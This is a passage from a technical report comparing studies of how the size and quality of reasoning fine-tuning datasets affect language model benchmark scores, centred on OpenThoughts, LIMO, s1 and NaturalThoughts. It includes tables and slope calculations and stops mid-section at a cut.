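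The developers then fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled model on another 3,000 examples, chosen for difficulty. Its AIME24 score rose from 72.6 to 77.9 and its AIME25 score from 54.9 to 67.5. Evidently, a small, hard set could still improve the model's competition mathematics after it had trained on 800,000 examples. The benefit may be narrow, however. When the developers fine-tuned their own model on the same 3,000 examples, its AIME scores rose but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 64.3 to 60.6.

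## What do the OpenThoughts scaling curves show?

Unlike DeepSeek, the OpenThoughts project published results from the same student model trained on datasets of different sizes. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on samples of one dataset that ranged from about 300 examples to a million, and its scores on most hard tests kept rising. For this student and this dataset, more data still helped after the first thousand examples. The speed of the rise is less certain, because the training settings changed along with the size of the dataset.

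The project also released four datasets of increasing size. The scores of the models trained on them are not a scaling curve, though they are easily mistaken for one.

### Four datasets, four recipes

The first release, Bespoke-Stratos-17K, used the same question sources as Sky-T1, an earlier open reasoning project, with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini checked the solutions, and the developers discarded the wrong ones. For OpenThoughts-114K, they drew more questions from the same sources and kept R1 as the teacher. OpenThoughts2-1M added new sources, including 600,000 checked examples from the OpenR1-Math dataset. OpenThoughts3-1.2M used a new selection of questions, a new teacher (QwQ-32B) and 16 answers to each question. Its developers no longer checked the answers.

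| 7B model | Examples | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1,000,000 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3 | 1,200,000 | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Every release improved on the one before it on all four tests, but the recipe changed along with the size, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate, especially in the last step. OpenThoughts3 is only 20% larger than OpenThoughts2, but the AIME25 score rose by 14.6 points, more than the 13.4 points gained with the previous, almost ninefold increase in size. If size alone explained the last gain, a tenfold increase would add more than 180 points on a 100-point scale.

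The step from 17,000 to 114,000 examples comes closest to a change in size alone, because the teacher and the question sources stayed the same. The AIME25 score doubled, a gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase in examples. This estimate is rough because the developers also made small changes to how they checked answers.

A dataset's recipe can matter more than its size. In a separate experiment, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, and it scored 34.0 on AIME24. OpenThinker, trained on more than nine times as many examples from the older recipe, scored 29.3.

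### LIMO's comparison with OpenThoughts-114K

Much of the support for the harm claim came from a 32B model fine-tuned on OpenThoughts-114K for the LIMO paper. The model scored 50.2 on AIME24 and 80.6 on MATH500.

Guha and colleagues used the same dataset to train a considerably stronger model than the one in LIMO's comparison. Their 32B model, OpenThinker-32B, averaged 83.7 across AIME24, MATH500 and AMC23 (40 problems from an easier competition). With the AIME24 and MATH500 scores that LIMO reported, it would have needed 120 out of 100 on AMC23 to reach that average.

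Grading may account for part of the discrepancy. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text before checking it. Guha and colleagues used two such programs to grade one model, trained on a filtered version of OpenThoughts-114K, and its MATH500 score was 55.0 with one and 82.2 with the other. LIMO may still be the better dataset for competition mathematics, but its reported lead is a poor measure of any harm from the extra data.

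### Choosing a recipe at a fixed size

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to design OpenThoughts3, making one design decision at a time. For each option, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the scores on eight tests in mathematics, programming and science. They kept the best option, or a close second that was easier to scale up. They set aside four other tests, including AIME25, until they had finished.

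With the number of examples fixed, these experiments show how much the other choices matter:

| Decision | Stronger option | Average | Weaker option | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of programming questions | Code golf puzzles | 38.8 | Database queries | 21.6 |
| Number of programming sources | 2 | 41.3 | 16 | 36.4 |
| Selecting mathematics questions | Longest model responses | 41.9 | A simple text classifier | 35.6 |
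| Selecting mathematics answers | At random | 41.6 | Verified by GPT | 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |

The source of the questions made the biggest difference. Before fine-tuning, the student averaged about 31 on the eight tests. Training on 31,600 database questions, with R1 as the teacher, lowered that to 21.6. Other datasets of the same size improved the student, so a poor choice of questions can make a model worse even when the teacher is strong.

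Selecting hard questions helped, as it had for s1 and LIMO. For programming, the best filter kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult. For mathematics and science, it kept the questions to which a model gave the longest responses. The best filter added about 4 points over random selection in mathematics and 6 in programming.

The experiments give less support to s1's emphasis on diversity. Drawing programming questions from two good sources worked better than drawing them from 16, and Guha and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics and science. These results don't directly contradict s1, because its questions were spread across subjects, while the questions here were spread across collections of uneven quality.

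Filtering the answers didn't help. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. In mathematics, no filter beat random selection. This is consistent with the results for s1K, which worked well although an automated grader judged only about half of its answers correct. Yet the project's earlier announcement of its first 32B model, Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, had named verifying traces as one of three ways to train strong reasoning models, along with using more data and a larger model. When the team later retrained on an unverified version of OpenThoughts-114K, the 7B model improved by 3.1 points on average and the 32B model lost 2.4.

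The filtering experiment also includes a small test of quantity. As a baseline, Guha and colleagues trained on all 63,200 mathematics answers and got an average score of 41.9, 0.3 points higher than with a random half. This difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. On a logarithmic axis, doubling the data is less than a third of a tenfold increase, so noise could easily hide a modest gain.

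QwQ-32B was the better teacher, which is surprising because R1 scored higher across the project's 12 tests (65.3 against 64.2). Guha and colleagues conclude that the stronger model isn't always the better teacher. The result is less surprising for competition mathematics, where QwQ-32B scored slightly higher than R1 (78.3 against 76.0 on AIME24). Its lead as a teacher of programming is harder to explain, because R1 did better on two of the three programming tests used to choose the recipe.

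### Rerunning the winners at different sizes

Experiments at one dataset size can't show what more data would do, so Guha and colleagues took the winning option from each step and trained on samples of 316 to 31,600 examples.

OpenThoughts reports a strong positive relationship between dataset size and score. Later recipes also produced higher scores across the range of sizes, and the largest improvements came from choosing question sources, filtering questions and changing the teacher model. The trend was clearer in mathematics and programming than in science.

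A better recipe therefore raised the curve without flattening it. Over this range, Guha and colleagues gained from both better selection and more data.

The dataset that resulted from these choices, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science, made from about 75,000 questions with 16 answers each. The team then fine-tuned the same student on increasingly large samples of it, up to about a million examples. Scores on many of the tests kept improving up to the largest sample, although MATH500 and AMC23 were close to saturation and scores on one very hard general test did not improve.

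### One curve with all its numbers

The paper presents most of these curves only as plots. One exception is the curve for LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to May 2024, which the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference gives with its values. Guha and colleagues measured the following scores:

| Examples | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| 300 | 19.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 |
| 3,000 | 32.6 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 |
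| 30,000 | 46.1 |
| 100,000 | 43.5 |
| 300,000 | 48.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 55.4 |

The score rose by 33 points between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, an average of 11 points per tenfold increase. This comes close to the experiment that would separate the plateau reading from the others, because the test is hard and the student model and the source of the examples stayed the same as the dataset grew. A rise that large on 511 problems can't be due to chance. It rules out a plateau at 1,000 examples here, unless the gain came from the changes in training settings rather than from the data.

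The left end of the curve is also a problem for the large-gain claim. The student scored 36.2 on these problems before fine-tuning and 22.4 after a thousand examples, and it needed between 3,000 and 10,000 examples to recover. One possible reason is that a small sample teaches the model to begin long traces but not to finish them properly. Another is that only about a fifth of OpenThoughts3 is programming, so a representative sample of a thousand would contain roughly 200 programming examples. LIMO and s1 mostly tested mathematics with a larger student, so the drop doesn't refute their results, but it does show that a thousand examples from a good dataset won't improve every model on every test.

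The LiveCodeBench score fell by 2.6 points between 30,000 and 100,000 examples, and scores on the other programming tests dropped slightly at the same size. Guha and colleagues broke the LiveCodeBench results down by difficulty and found that the whole drop came from the easy problems, while accuracy on medium and hard problems kept rising. Other curves also have dips and jumps. Retraining and retesting on the same data produced some variation, but not enough to fully explain them. The drop in programming scores coincides with a fourfold increase in batch size for runs with more than 31,600 examples.

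The student's score was roughly flat between 30,000 and 100,000 examples, then rose 12 points with the next tenfold increase in data. A single flat stretch, such as the one LIMO found between 800 and 1,200 examples, is therefore weak evidence that more data won't help.

### The slope on AIME24

For AIME24, the paper gives scores from three separate runs with the OpenThoughts3 recipe. Together with the student's scores before fine-tuning, they provide a rough curve:

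| Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1,200,000 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases gives the slope on a logarithmic axis:

(54.3 − 34.0) / log₁₀(100,000 / 12,000) = 20.3 / 0.92 ≈ 22 points

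(69.0 − 54.3) / log₁₀(1,200,000 / 100,000) = 14.7 / 1.08 ≈ 14 points

The curve keeps rising, but its slope on the logarithmic axis falls by more than a third, so returns shrink faster than a straight line on that axis would imply. Each additional thousand examples added about 0.23 points between 12,000 and 100,000 examples, but only about 0.013 points between 100,000 and 1,200,000.

Still, 14 points is a substantial gain on a test where a plateau would mean almost none. It is also close to the slope in LIMO's own results, which is 4.8 points per doubling, or about 16 per tenfold increase. The two experiments used different students and sizes, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

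The calculation has several weaknesses. The three runs come from different experiments with different training settings. The 12,000 examples came from a study of trace length that kept only completed traces. Each AIME24 score is an average over ten attempts, which reduces the effect of luck on individual answers, but the test has only 30 problems. The paper reports scores in different places between 29.3 and 31.3 on AIME24 for the first OpenThinker model, so a repeated measurement can shift by about two points, which is small beside gains of 15 and 20.

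The last run is a more serious concern. On LiveCodeBench, the first two runs closely match the full curve, which is at 40.0 with 10,000 examples and 43.5 with 100,000. But the final model scored 64.5, while the curve had reached only 55.4 at a million examples. An extra 20% of data is unlikely to add 9 points, so the final model probably benefited from some other difference in training or testing. If that difference also raised its AIME24 score, the true slope above 100,000 examples is less than 14 points.

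The gain was slightly smaller on AIME25, where the score rose from 41.0 with 100,000 examples to 53.3 with 1,200,000, or about 11 points per tenfold increase. This is useful evidence because Guha and colleagues hadn't used AIME25 to choose the recipe. The rise is also unlikely to come from leaked test problems, which a bigger dataset is more likely to include by accident. The mathematics questions in OpenThoughts3 come from a model-written collection from 2024, before the AIME25 competition took place, and the team also removed questions that closely resembled test items.

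### Small and large datasets with the same student

In the comparison of s1 with DeepSeek's distilled model, the students and teachers differed as well as the datasets. Guha and colleagues removed the difference in students by fine-tuning the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on s1.1, LIMO and samples of three large collections: OpenThoughts3, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano data and a dataset called AM. The paper's main figure plots the scores on AIME25, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench against the number of examples.

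The OpenThoughts paper reports that OpenThoughts3 outperformed the other datasets across the range of sizes. Its smaller samples are not the best thousand or ten thousand examples that someone could pick from the dataset, so careful selection might improve the results at small sizes and make the gain from adding data look smaller. The s1.1 and LIMO datasets are attempts at that kind of selection, and neither beat the curve with this 7B student model. However, their developers chose questions that would challenge much larger models, so a 7B model may not be the fairest test of them.

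The gap between those two datasets and a million examples of OpenThoughts3 reflects both quantity and quality, because the questions and teachers also differ. Only comparisons between points on a single dataset's curve come close to isolating the effect of quantity.

The large datasets also differ a great deal from one another, as the results for their full or nearly full versions show:

| Dataset | Examples | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond |
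|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| Nemotron Nano | 1,000,000 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 52.9 |
| AM | 1,400,000 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 48.3 |

The largest dataset gave the lowest scores. Its AIME24 score is 41 points below OpenThoughts3's, and nearly 6 points below the score from just 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples. Supporters of the less-is-more claim can fairly cite this as evidence that a small, good dataset can beat one more than a hundred times its size, but it isn't evidence that more examples of the same quality add nothing.

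Trace length seems to be part of what "quality" means. Guha and colleagues took the 12,000 examples and removed the passages in which the teacher doubted or rechecked its work, which cut the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 330. The student's AIME24 score fell from 34.0 to 5.0, below its score before fine-tuning. This fits the poor results from NuminaMath's short solutions in LIMO's comparison.

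### A hundred thousand examples against DeepSeek's 800,000

DeepSeek's distilled 7B model provides another test of quality against size. The paper's main results put it below the student trained on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples on four of these six tests:

| Test | OpenThoughts3 (100,000) | DeepSeek 7B (800,000) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.3 | 51.3 |
| AIME25 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
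| GPQA Diamond | 51.0 | 33.2 |
| AMC23 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.7 | 48.7 |

The most striking difference, almost 18 points on GPQA Diamond, is probably a measurement error. In a later experiment on repeated sampling, Guha and colleagues report that the same DeepSeek model averaged 48.8 on GPQA Diamond over 43 runs, and 55.0 on AIME24. DeepSeek reports nearly the same scores, 49.1 and 55.5. With these scores, the lead on GPQA Diamond shrinks to about 2 points and the lead on AIME24 disappears.

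The correction also shrinks the project's headline result, the final OpenThinker3 model's lead over DeepSeek's model on GPQA Diamond. The lead reported in the abstract is 20.5 points, but it falls to about 5 with the higher score for DeepSeek's model.

It is safer to conclude that an eighth of the data produced a roughly equal model than a better one. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the datasets, because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics and used a different teacher. The result does weaken one argument against small datasets, that a model needs something like DeepSeek's 800,000 examples to reach DeepSeek's scores. But the OpenThoughts3 student gained another 12 to 15 points on the two AIME tests when the team gave it the rest of the data.

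### How far the curve could continue

A student model that learns only by imitation might stop improving once it gets close to its teacher's performance. In the first version of the paper, Guha and colleagues listed as an open question whether such models "eventually plateau or surpass the teacher". The conference version omits the list of open questions but reports the same headline scores.

The final 7B model still trailed its teacher, QwQ-32B, on the hard tests. On AIME24 it scored 69.0, while QwQ-32B scored 78.3. At 14 points per tenfold increase in data, closing that gap would take nearly five times as much data, or close to six million examples. The slope was already falling, so the real number would probably be higher, and a 7B model may not be able to match QwQ-32B's score at all. On MATH500 the 7B model scored 90.0, nearly matching QwQ-32B's 90.6.

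A student model can outperform its teacher. The student outscored QwQ-32B by 72.4 to 69.9 on JEEBench, a set of 515 questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In another experiment, Guha and colleagues had R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions by ideological direction, five times each. They kept the traces that agreed with the majority answer and fine-tuned a 7B model on them. It classified 81.9% of new opinions correctly, compared with 73.9% for R1. The majority vote removed many of R1's occasional mistakes, so the 7B model learned from answers that were better than R1's average. This kind of filtering is easier when the answer is one of three labels than when it is a long mathematical argument.

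The gap between student and teacher may also help reconcile these curves with s1's result. After a thousand examples, s1's student was already close to its teacher, Gemini. The 7B student in the OpenThoughts experiments started more than 60 points below its teacher on AIME24, so it had much more room to improve by imitation.

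## Do other studies find that more reasoning data helps?

Most studies that vary the size of a reasoning dataset find that scores keep rising well beyond a thousand examples. A 2026 survey nevertheless concludes that fine-tuning for reasoning depends more on the quality and structure of the data than on its quantity. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the survey's evidence shows how well small datasets work, which is little help in judging whether larger ones work better.

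### Random samples from one pool

Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran one of the cleaner tests in *NaturalThoughts*. They took 2.8 million questions from many subjects and had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning traces for a sample of them. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random selections of 1,000 to 500,000 examples. Because the selections were random, the examples added in the larger ones should be about as good as those in the smaller ones, which wasn't true in the s1 and LIMO experiments.

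Two of their four tests are very large. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions and SuperGPQA has 26,529, both across a wide range of academic subjects.

| Random examples | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the student scored 29.0 on GPQA Diamond and 49.1 on MATH500. The first thousand examples added 8.1 and 8.7 points, and the other 499,000 added 11.2 and 14.5. More than half of the gain on each benchmark therefore came after the first thousand. Li and colleagues present their results as contrary to the less-is-more hypothesis, and for this student they do contradict the claim that more examples bring no further gain beyond that point.

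The rise on MMLU-Pro is smaller, at 5.3 points, but harder to attribute to chance. The test has 12,000 questions, so the choice of questions contributes an error of less than half a point.

On GPQA Diamond, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples added only 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. A team that stopped at 10,000 would have reported a plateau. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples added 4.9 points, and the final increase to 500,000 added another 5.8.

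The amount of training also varied. Li and colleagues ran ten epochs on the smallest set, six on the next and eight on the two largest. Counting repeats, the largest run processed about 4 million examples, compared with 10,000 for the smallest. Some of the gain may come from this longer training. A fixed limit on updates, like the one in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), would have helped to rule that out.

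Two other students also improved on GPQA Diamond as the random sample grew:

| Random examples | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.1 | – | 63.5 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 65.6 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 67.6 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 48.6 | – |

The 70B student improved steadily with more data, by about 2 points for each tenfold increase here and by 2.3 on SuperGPQA. After training on 100,000 random examples, it outscored DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B, which was trained on 800,000, on three of the four tests. The exception was MATH500, where it scored 88.5 and DeepSeek's model scored 94.5. About half of DeepSeek's examples are mathematics, whereas Li and colleagues note that most of their own questions don't resemble those in mathematics tests.

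### How much selection added

At a thousand examples, careful selection gave no clear advantage. Li and colleagues trained the 8B student on LIMO's dataset and on s1's, both with traces from R1. The LIMO model scored below the model trained on a thousand random examples on all four tests. The s1 model roughly matched the random-data model and was slightly ahead on MATH500. This isn't quite a fair test of selection, because the questions in LIMO and s1 were chosen mainly for competition mathematics and three of the four tests cover much more.

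Selection helped more when Li and colleagues applied it to their own pool. One method favored long traces. Another favored traces that combined several strategies, such as checking and backtracking. A third kept questions on which R1 disagreed with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that doesn't write long traces, on the theory that these questions were harder. The 8B student's GPQA Diamond scores were:

| Selection | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
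|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.6 | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Long traces | 39.1 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| Varied strategies | 38.8 | 44.1 | 48.6 |
| Models disagree | 39.7 | 45.2 | 45.2 |

On this test, with 10,000 examples, choosing questions on which the models disagreed added 2.1 points, a little less than half of the 4.9 points gained by making the random set ten times larger. On GPQA Diamond, the advantage of choosing questions this way had almost disappeared by 500,000 examples.

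Some selection rules did worse than random selection. Spreading 10,000 examples evenly across topics gave a score of 32.7, almost 5 points lower, so topic variety was a poor guide to which examples would help.

The study's best evidence for a plateau comes from the set on which the models disagreed. Increasing that set from 100,000 to 500,000 examples left the GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro scores of models trained on it unchanged and lowered the SuperGPQA score by 1.5 points. But it is odd for two scores to stay the same to the decimal, so the published table may contain a mistake.

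### Larger datasets in code and mathematics

Researchers at Nvidia built even larger datasets for single subjects. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) accept that a small dataset can get a model to reason, but argue that the best programming scores require a large one. They had R1 write 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 questions, about 25 each. As they enlarged the dataset from 25,000 examples to its full size, LiveCodeBench scores rose without leveling off.

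However, the questions changed as the dataset grew. The researchers began with 13,000 questions from the CodeContests collection and sampled more solutions to them, which brought large gains up to 100,000 examples. They then added solutions to about 4,500 of the hardest questions. Finally, they added questions from other sources, which produced the biggest improvement.

Their other results suggest how much the new questions mattered. A 14B student scored 54.1 on LiveCodeBench with 445,618 examples from CodeContests and 59.4 with the full dataset. The full dataset is only 1.65 times as large, so the 5.3-point gain is equivalent to about 24 points per tenfold increase in data, more than twice the average slope of the OpenThoughts programming curve. The increase in size alone is unlikely to explain that. Ahmad and colleagues credit the largest gains to more "unique, varied, and difficult questions".

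They also compared 151,251 solutions from the CodeContests examples that passed every test with the same number that failed every test. The 14B student scored 47.0 after training on the correct solutions and 52.3 after training on the incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions came from harder questions, and that difficulty apparently mattered more than whether the code worked. The experiment didn't include a random sample of 151,251, which would have been the natural baseline for measuring the effect of size.

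Adding 356,000 C++ solutions to the Python dataset enlarged it by almost half, but whether the extra data helped depended on the test. On LiveCodeBench, which measures Python, the 14B student's score went from 59.4 to 59.7 and a 32B student's went from 61.7 to 61.5. On a test that requires C++, the 32B student's points total rose from 145.5 to 175.5.

For mathematics, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, describe OpenMathReasoning, a set of 540,000 problems with 3.2 million solutions by R1 and QwQ-32B. They combined it with 2.3 million examples of related tasks, such as solving problems with the help of code, and fine-tuned the same four Qwen starting models that DeepSeek had used. They also retested DeepSeek's students under their own conditions:

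| Student | DeepSeek, AIME24 | OpenMathReasoning, AIME24 | DeepSeek, AIME25 | OpenMathReasoning, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.8 | 61.6 | 21.4 | 49.5 |
| 7B | 54.4 | 74.8 | 38.6 | 61.2 |
| 14B | 65.8 | 76.3 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| 32B | 66.9 | 76.5 | 51.8 | 62.5 |

The new dataset has about eight times as much mathematics as DeepSeek's, and every student trained on it did better. But Moshkov and colleagues published no curve of scores against dataset size, and they also trained for longer and used a second teacher. The gain on AIME24 fell from almost 35 points for the smallest student to under 10 for the largest. The two largest students had equal scores, within 3 points of R1's, so there may have been little left to learn from these teachers.

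The researchers also found a use for a small dataset. They wanted solutions that ran Python code partway through, but R1 and QwQ-32B didn't produce them when asked. LIMO's model did, on roughly half the problems. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that because it had been through so little fine-tuning, it still followed instructions well, an advantage that math benchmarks don't measure.

### Curves published in 2026

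Several newer studies vary dataset size directly, though most test something other than competition mathematics. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model to use information in documents supplied with the question. Its training sets were random subsets of a single pool, each contained in the next. The score was 13.7 before training, 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with all 9,625. The first thousand examples brought 71% of the total gain, and the score was still rising at the end, as the early-point reading would predict.

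A chemistry experiment in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found a steeper rise at larger dataset sizes. Increasing the data from 50,000 to 360,000 examples raised the score on the trained task from 19.3 to 32.5, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. Scores on other tasks stayed flat or fell slightly.

In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026), the model had to combine several facts without access to the source documents. Its score for matching the words of the correct answer was 21.7 before training, 22.6 after 20,000 examples and 38.6 after 80,000. Almost all of the gain came after the first 20,000 examples, contrary to the claim that a small number of examples produces a large gain. The researchers credit scale, since 18,000 random examples had done as well as the 20,000 selected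 ones. But the model mostly learned to format citations correctly, and it still cited the right evidence less than 3% of the time.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows how the same models can produce two different curves of score against amount of training data. The researchers trained the models on 10% to 100% of a dataset of three-step problems, then tested them on problems with three, five or seven steps. Each score is an average over three runs.

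| Share of the data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9 | 78.0 | 58.7 |
| 20% | 95.3 | 84.3 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 98.1 | 91.4 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 |

The last doubling of the training data added 1.2 points on three-step problems, the kind it contained, but 8.5 points on seven-step problems. Anyone who tested only three-step problems would have concluded that half the data was enough.

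*SWE-Master* (2026) is the only study in this group that reports a plateau. Its developers trained a model to fix problems in software projects, and its success rate rose from 6.2% with no examples to 57.8% with 60,000. They describe the growth as logarithmic, with the benefit of more data leveling off beyond 48,000 examples. But 60,000 is only 25% more than 48,000, so even steady growth of 15 points per tenfold increase in data would add just 1.5 points over that range. The apparent plateau may simply be logarithmic growth measured over a short range.

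### The case against quantity

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, review the research and conclude that reasoning "appears to be less dependent on data quantity" than other kinds of training. They cite six studies, which support different claims:

- s1 and LIMO showed that about a thousand examples can greatly improve reasoning.
- Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that as few as 10 examples can do so in extreme cases, even with corrupted content.
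- Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of selecting and generating mathematics data, and the survey cites them for the view that structure and quality matter more than scale.
- An earlier study by some of the survey's authors found that models that process images as well as text were relatively insensitive to the amount of fine-tuning data.
- Chen and colleagues (2025), who also worked on models of that kind, found that more fine-tuning data can hurt performance.

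The results with 10 examples and with a thousand support the claim that a small dataset can produce large gains, but they don't show what happens when the dataset grows. The finding that quality matters more than scale doesn't show this either, since both could matter. Beyond what s1 and LIMO had already reported, the two studies of models with image input give the most direct support for the claims that more data brings no further gain or does harm. Their results may not apply to text-only models with long traces.

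The survey's reference list includes OpenThoughts, NaturalThoughts and OpenCodeReasoning, but its paragraph on quantity cites none of them. These are the main studies in which performance rises with more data, so the paragraph is one-sided. Yu and colleagues do warn elsewhere that many conclusions about reasoning data are correlational, and they call for experiments that isolate one property at a time.

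Two other papers lend the survey's position some support. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that, on tasks where reasoning helps, a training set with 25 to 50% reasoning examples gives most of the benefit. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) concludes that distillation doesn't strictly require flawless traces or a wide range of prompts. But while a model may not need many different questions to start reasoning, it may still do better with them, as Ahmad and colleagues found in programming.

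Li and colleagues provide better evidence of harm from their tests of 7B models released by the OpenThoughts project. The MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.1 with 10,000 examples to 62.8 with 100,000, then fell to 59.1 with 1.2 million. Over that last step, MATH500 rose by 3 points and GPQA Diamond by 5. A drop of 3.7 points on 12,032 questions is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, though the project also changed its training settings between these runs. Training on so much mathematics and programming may have made the model lose some of its broader knowledge.

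### Three shapes that look alike

A plateau, a straight line and a power law make very different predictions about the next million examples. Let S be the score, N the number of examples, and the other letters positive constants:

- Straight line on a logarithmic axis, the form described earlier: S = a + b · log₁₀(N).
- Power law: S = 100 − c · N^(−α). Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Researchers often fit curves of this kind to pre-training.
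- Leveling off: S = L − d · N^(−β). The score approaches a ceiling, L, that is below 100.

Suppose a model scores 40 with 1,000 examples and 60 with 100,000. All three formulas can match both scores exactly. With a ceiling of 65 for the last one, they predict:

| Examples | Straight line | Power law | Leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| 100,000 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
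| 1,000,000 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 62.8 |

At 10,000 examples, the straight line and the power law are one point apart, and the curve with a ceiling is less than 4 points above the line. Neither gap is much more than one AIME problem, so a single test of that size can't distinguish the three. They differ enough to distinguish only at a million examples, beyond the range of the data. The curve with a ceiling also has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through almost any three data points with shrinking gains, and a perfect fit to them would not be evidence of a ceiling.

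The 70B student's GPQA Diamond scores are a real example of this problem. It scored 63.5 and 67.6 at the smallest and largest dataset sizes. From those two scores, a straight line predicts 65.55 at 10,000 examples and a power law predicts 65.61. The measured score was 65.6.

Some measured curves fit none of these shapes. All three formulas predict steady or shrinking gains, but the 8B student's gains on GPQA Diamond grew with each step, from 0.5 points for the first tenfold increase to a rate of about 8 points per tenfold increase for the last. On AIME24, the OpenThoughts gains shrank instead. Chance or changes in training settings could have bent both curves.

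### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different ranges of dataset size. LIMO's experiment covered a fivefold increase in data, while Li and colleagues covered a 500-fold increase. At the 70B student's rate of 2 points per tenfold increase, LIMO's fivefold increase would have raised the score by about 1.4 points, far too little to detect on 30 problems.

The content of the added examples probably explains more. In OpenCodeReasoning, harder and more varied questions raised scores, but adding C++ solutions did not improve Python scores. Extra chemistry data improved chemistry scores but few others. Performance on a test seems to depend on the number of examples useful for that test, which can stay the same while the dataset grows.

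Comparisons such as LIMO's also mixed quality with quantity, whereas the studies that drew random samples from one pool generally found rising scores.

The training method can change the effect of adding data. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) used the same student model throughout, ran each experiment three times, and compared training on bare answers with training that included reasoning. The researchers concluded that the effect of dataset size depends on the form of the training answers and on how much of the model is updated during training.

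## Does the gain come from new examples or from more training?

The gain probably comes from both, but most published curves don't separate the two effects. Training on a larger dataset usually means more weight updates, so a score that rises with the number of examples may partly reflect longer training. The most useful experiment suggests that extra passes through the same data help most at first, and that new examples help more once the model has seen the old ones several times. At the dataset sizes researchers have tested, training on several answers to one question also seems to work about as well as training on the same number of answers to different questions.

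### Four meanings of "more data"

"More data" can refer to any of four quantities: distinct questions, answers per question, tokens, or weight updates. Simple arithmetic connects them:

- examples = questions × answers per question
- tokens = examples × average length
- updates = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

Two datasets with similar numbers of examples can therefore differ greatly in other ways. The 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3 cover 75,000 questions, or fewer if the programming questions include duplicates, which Guha and colleagues didn't remove. If its traces average about 11,600 tokens, as they did in the sample of 12,000, OpenThoughts3 has about 14 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's 800,000 examples have about 4.3 billion. It would then have more than three times as many tokens as DeepSeek's dataset, but only one and a half times as many examples.

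### How training grew along the OpenThoughts curve

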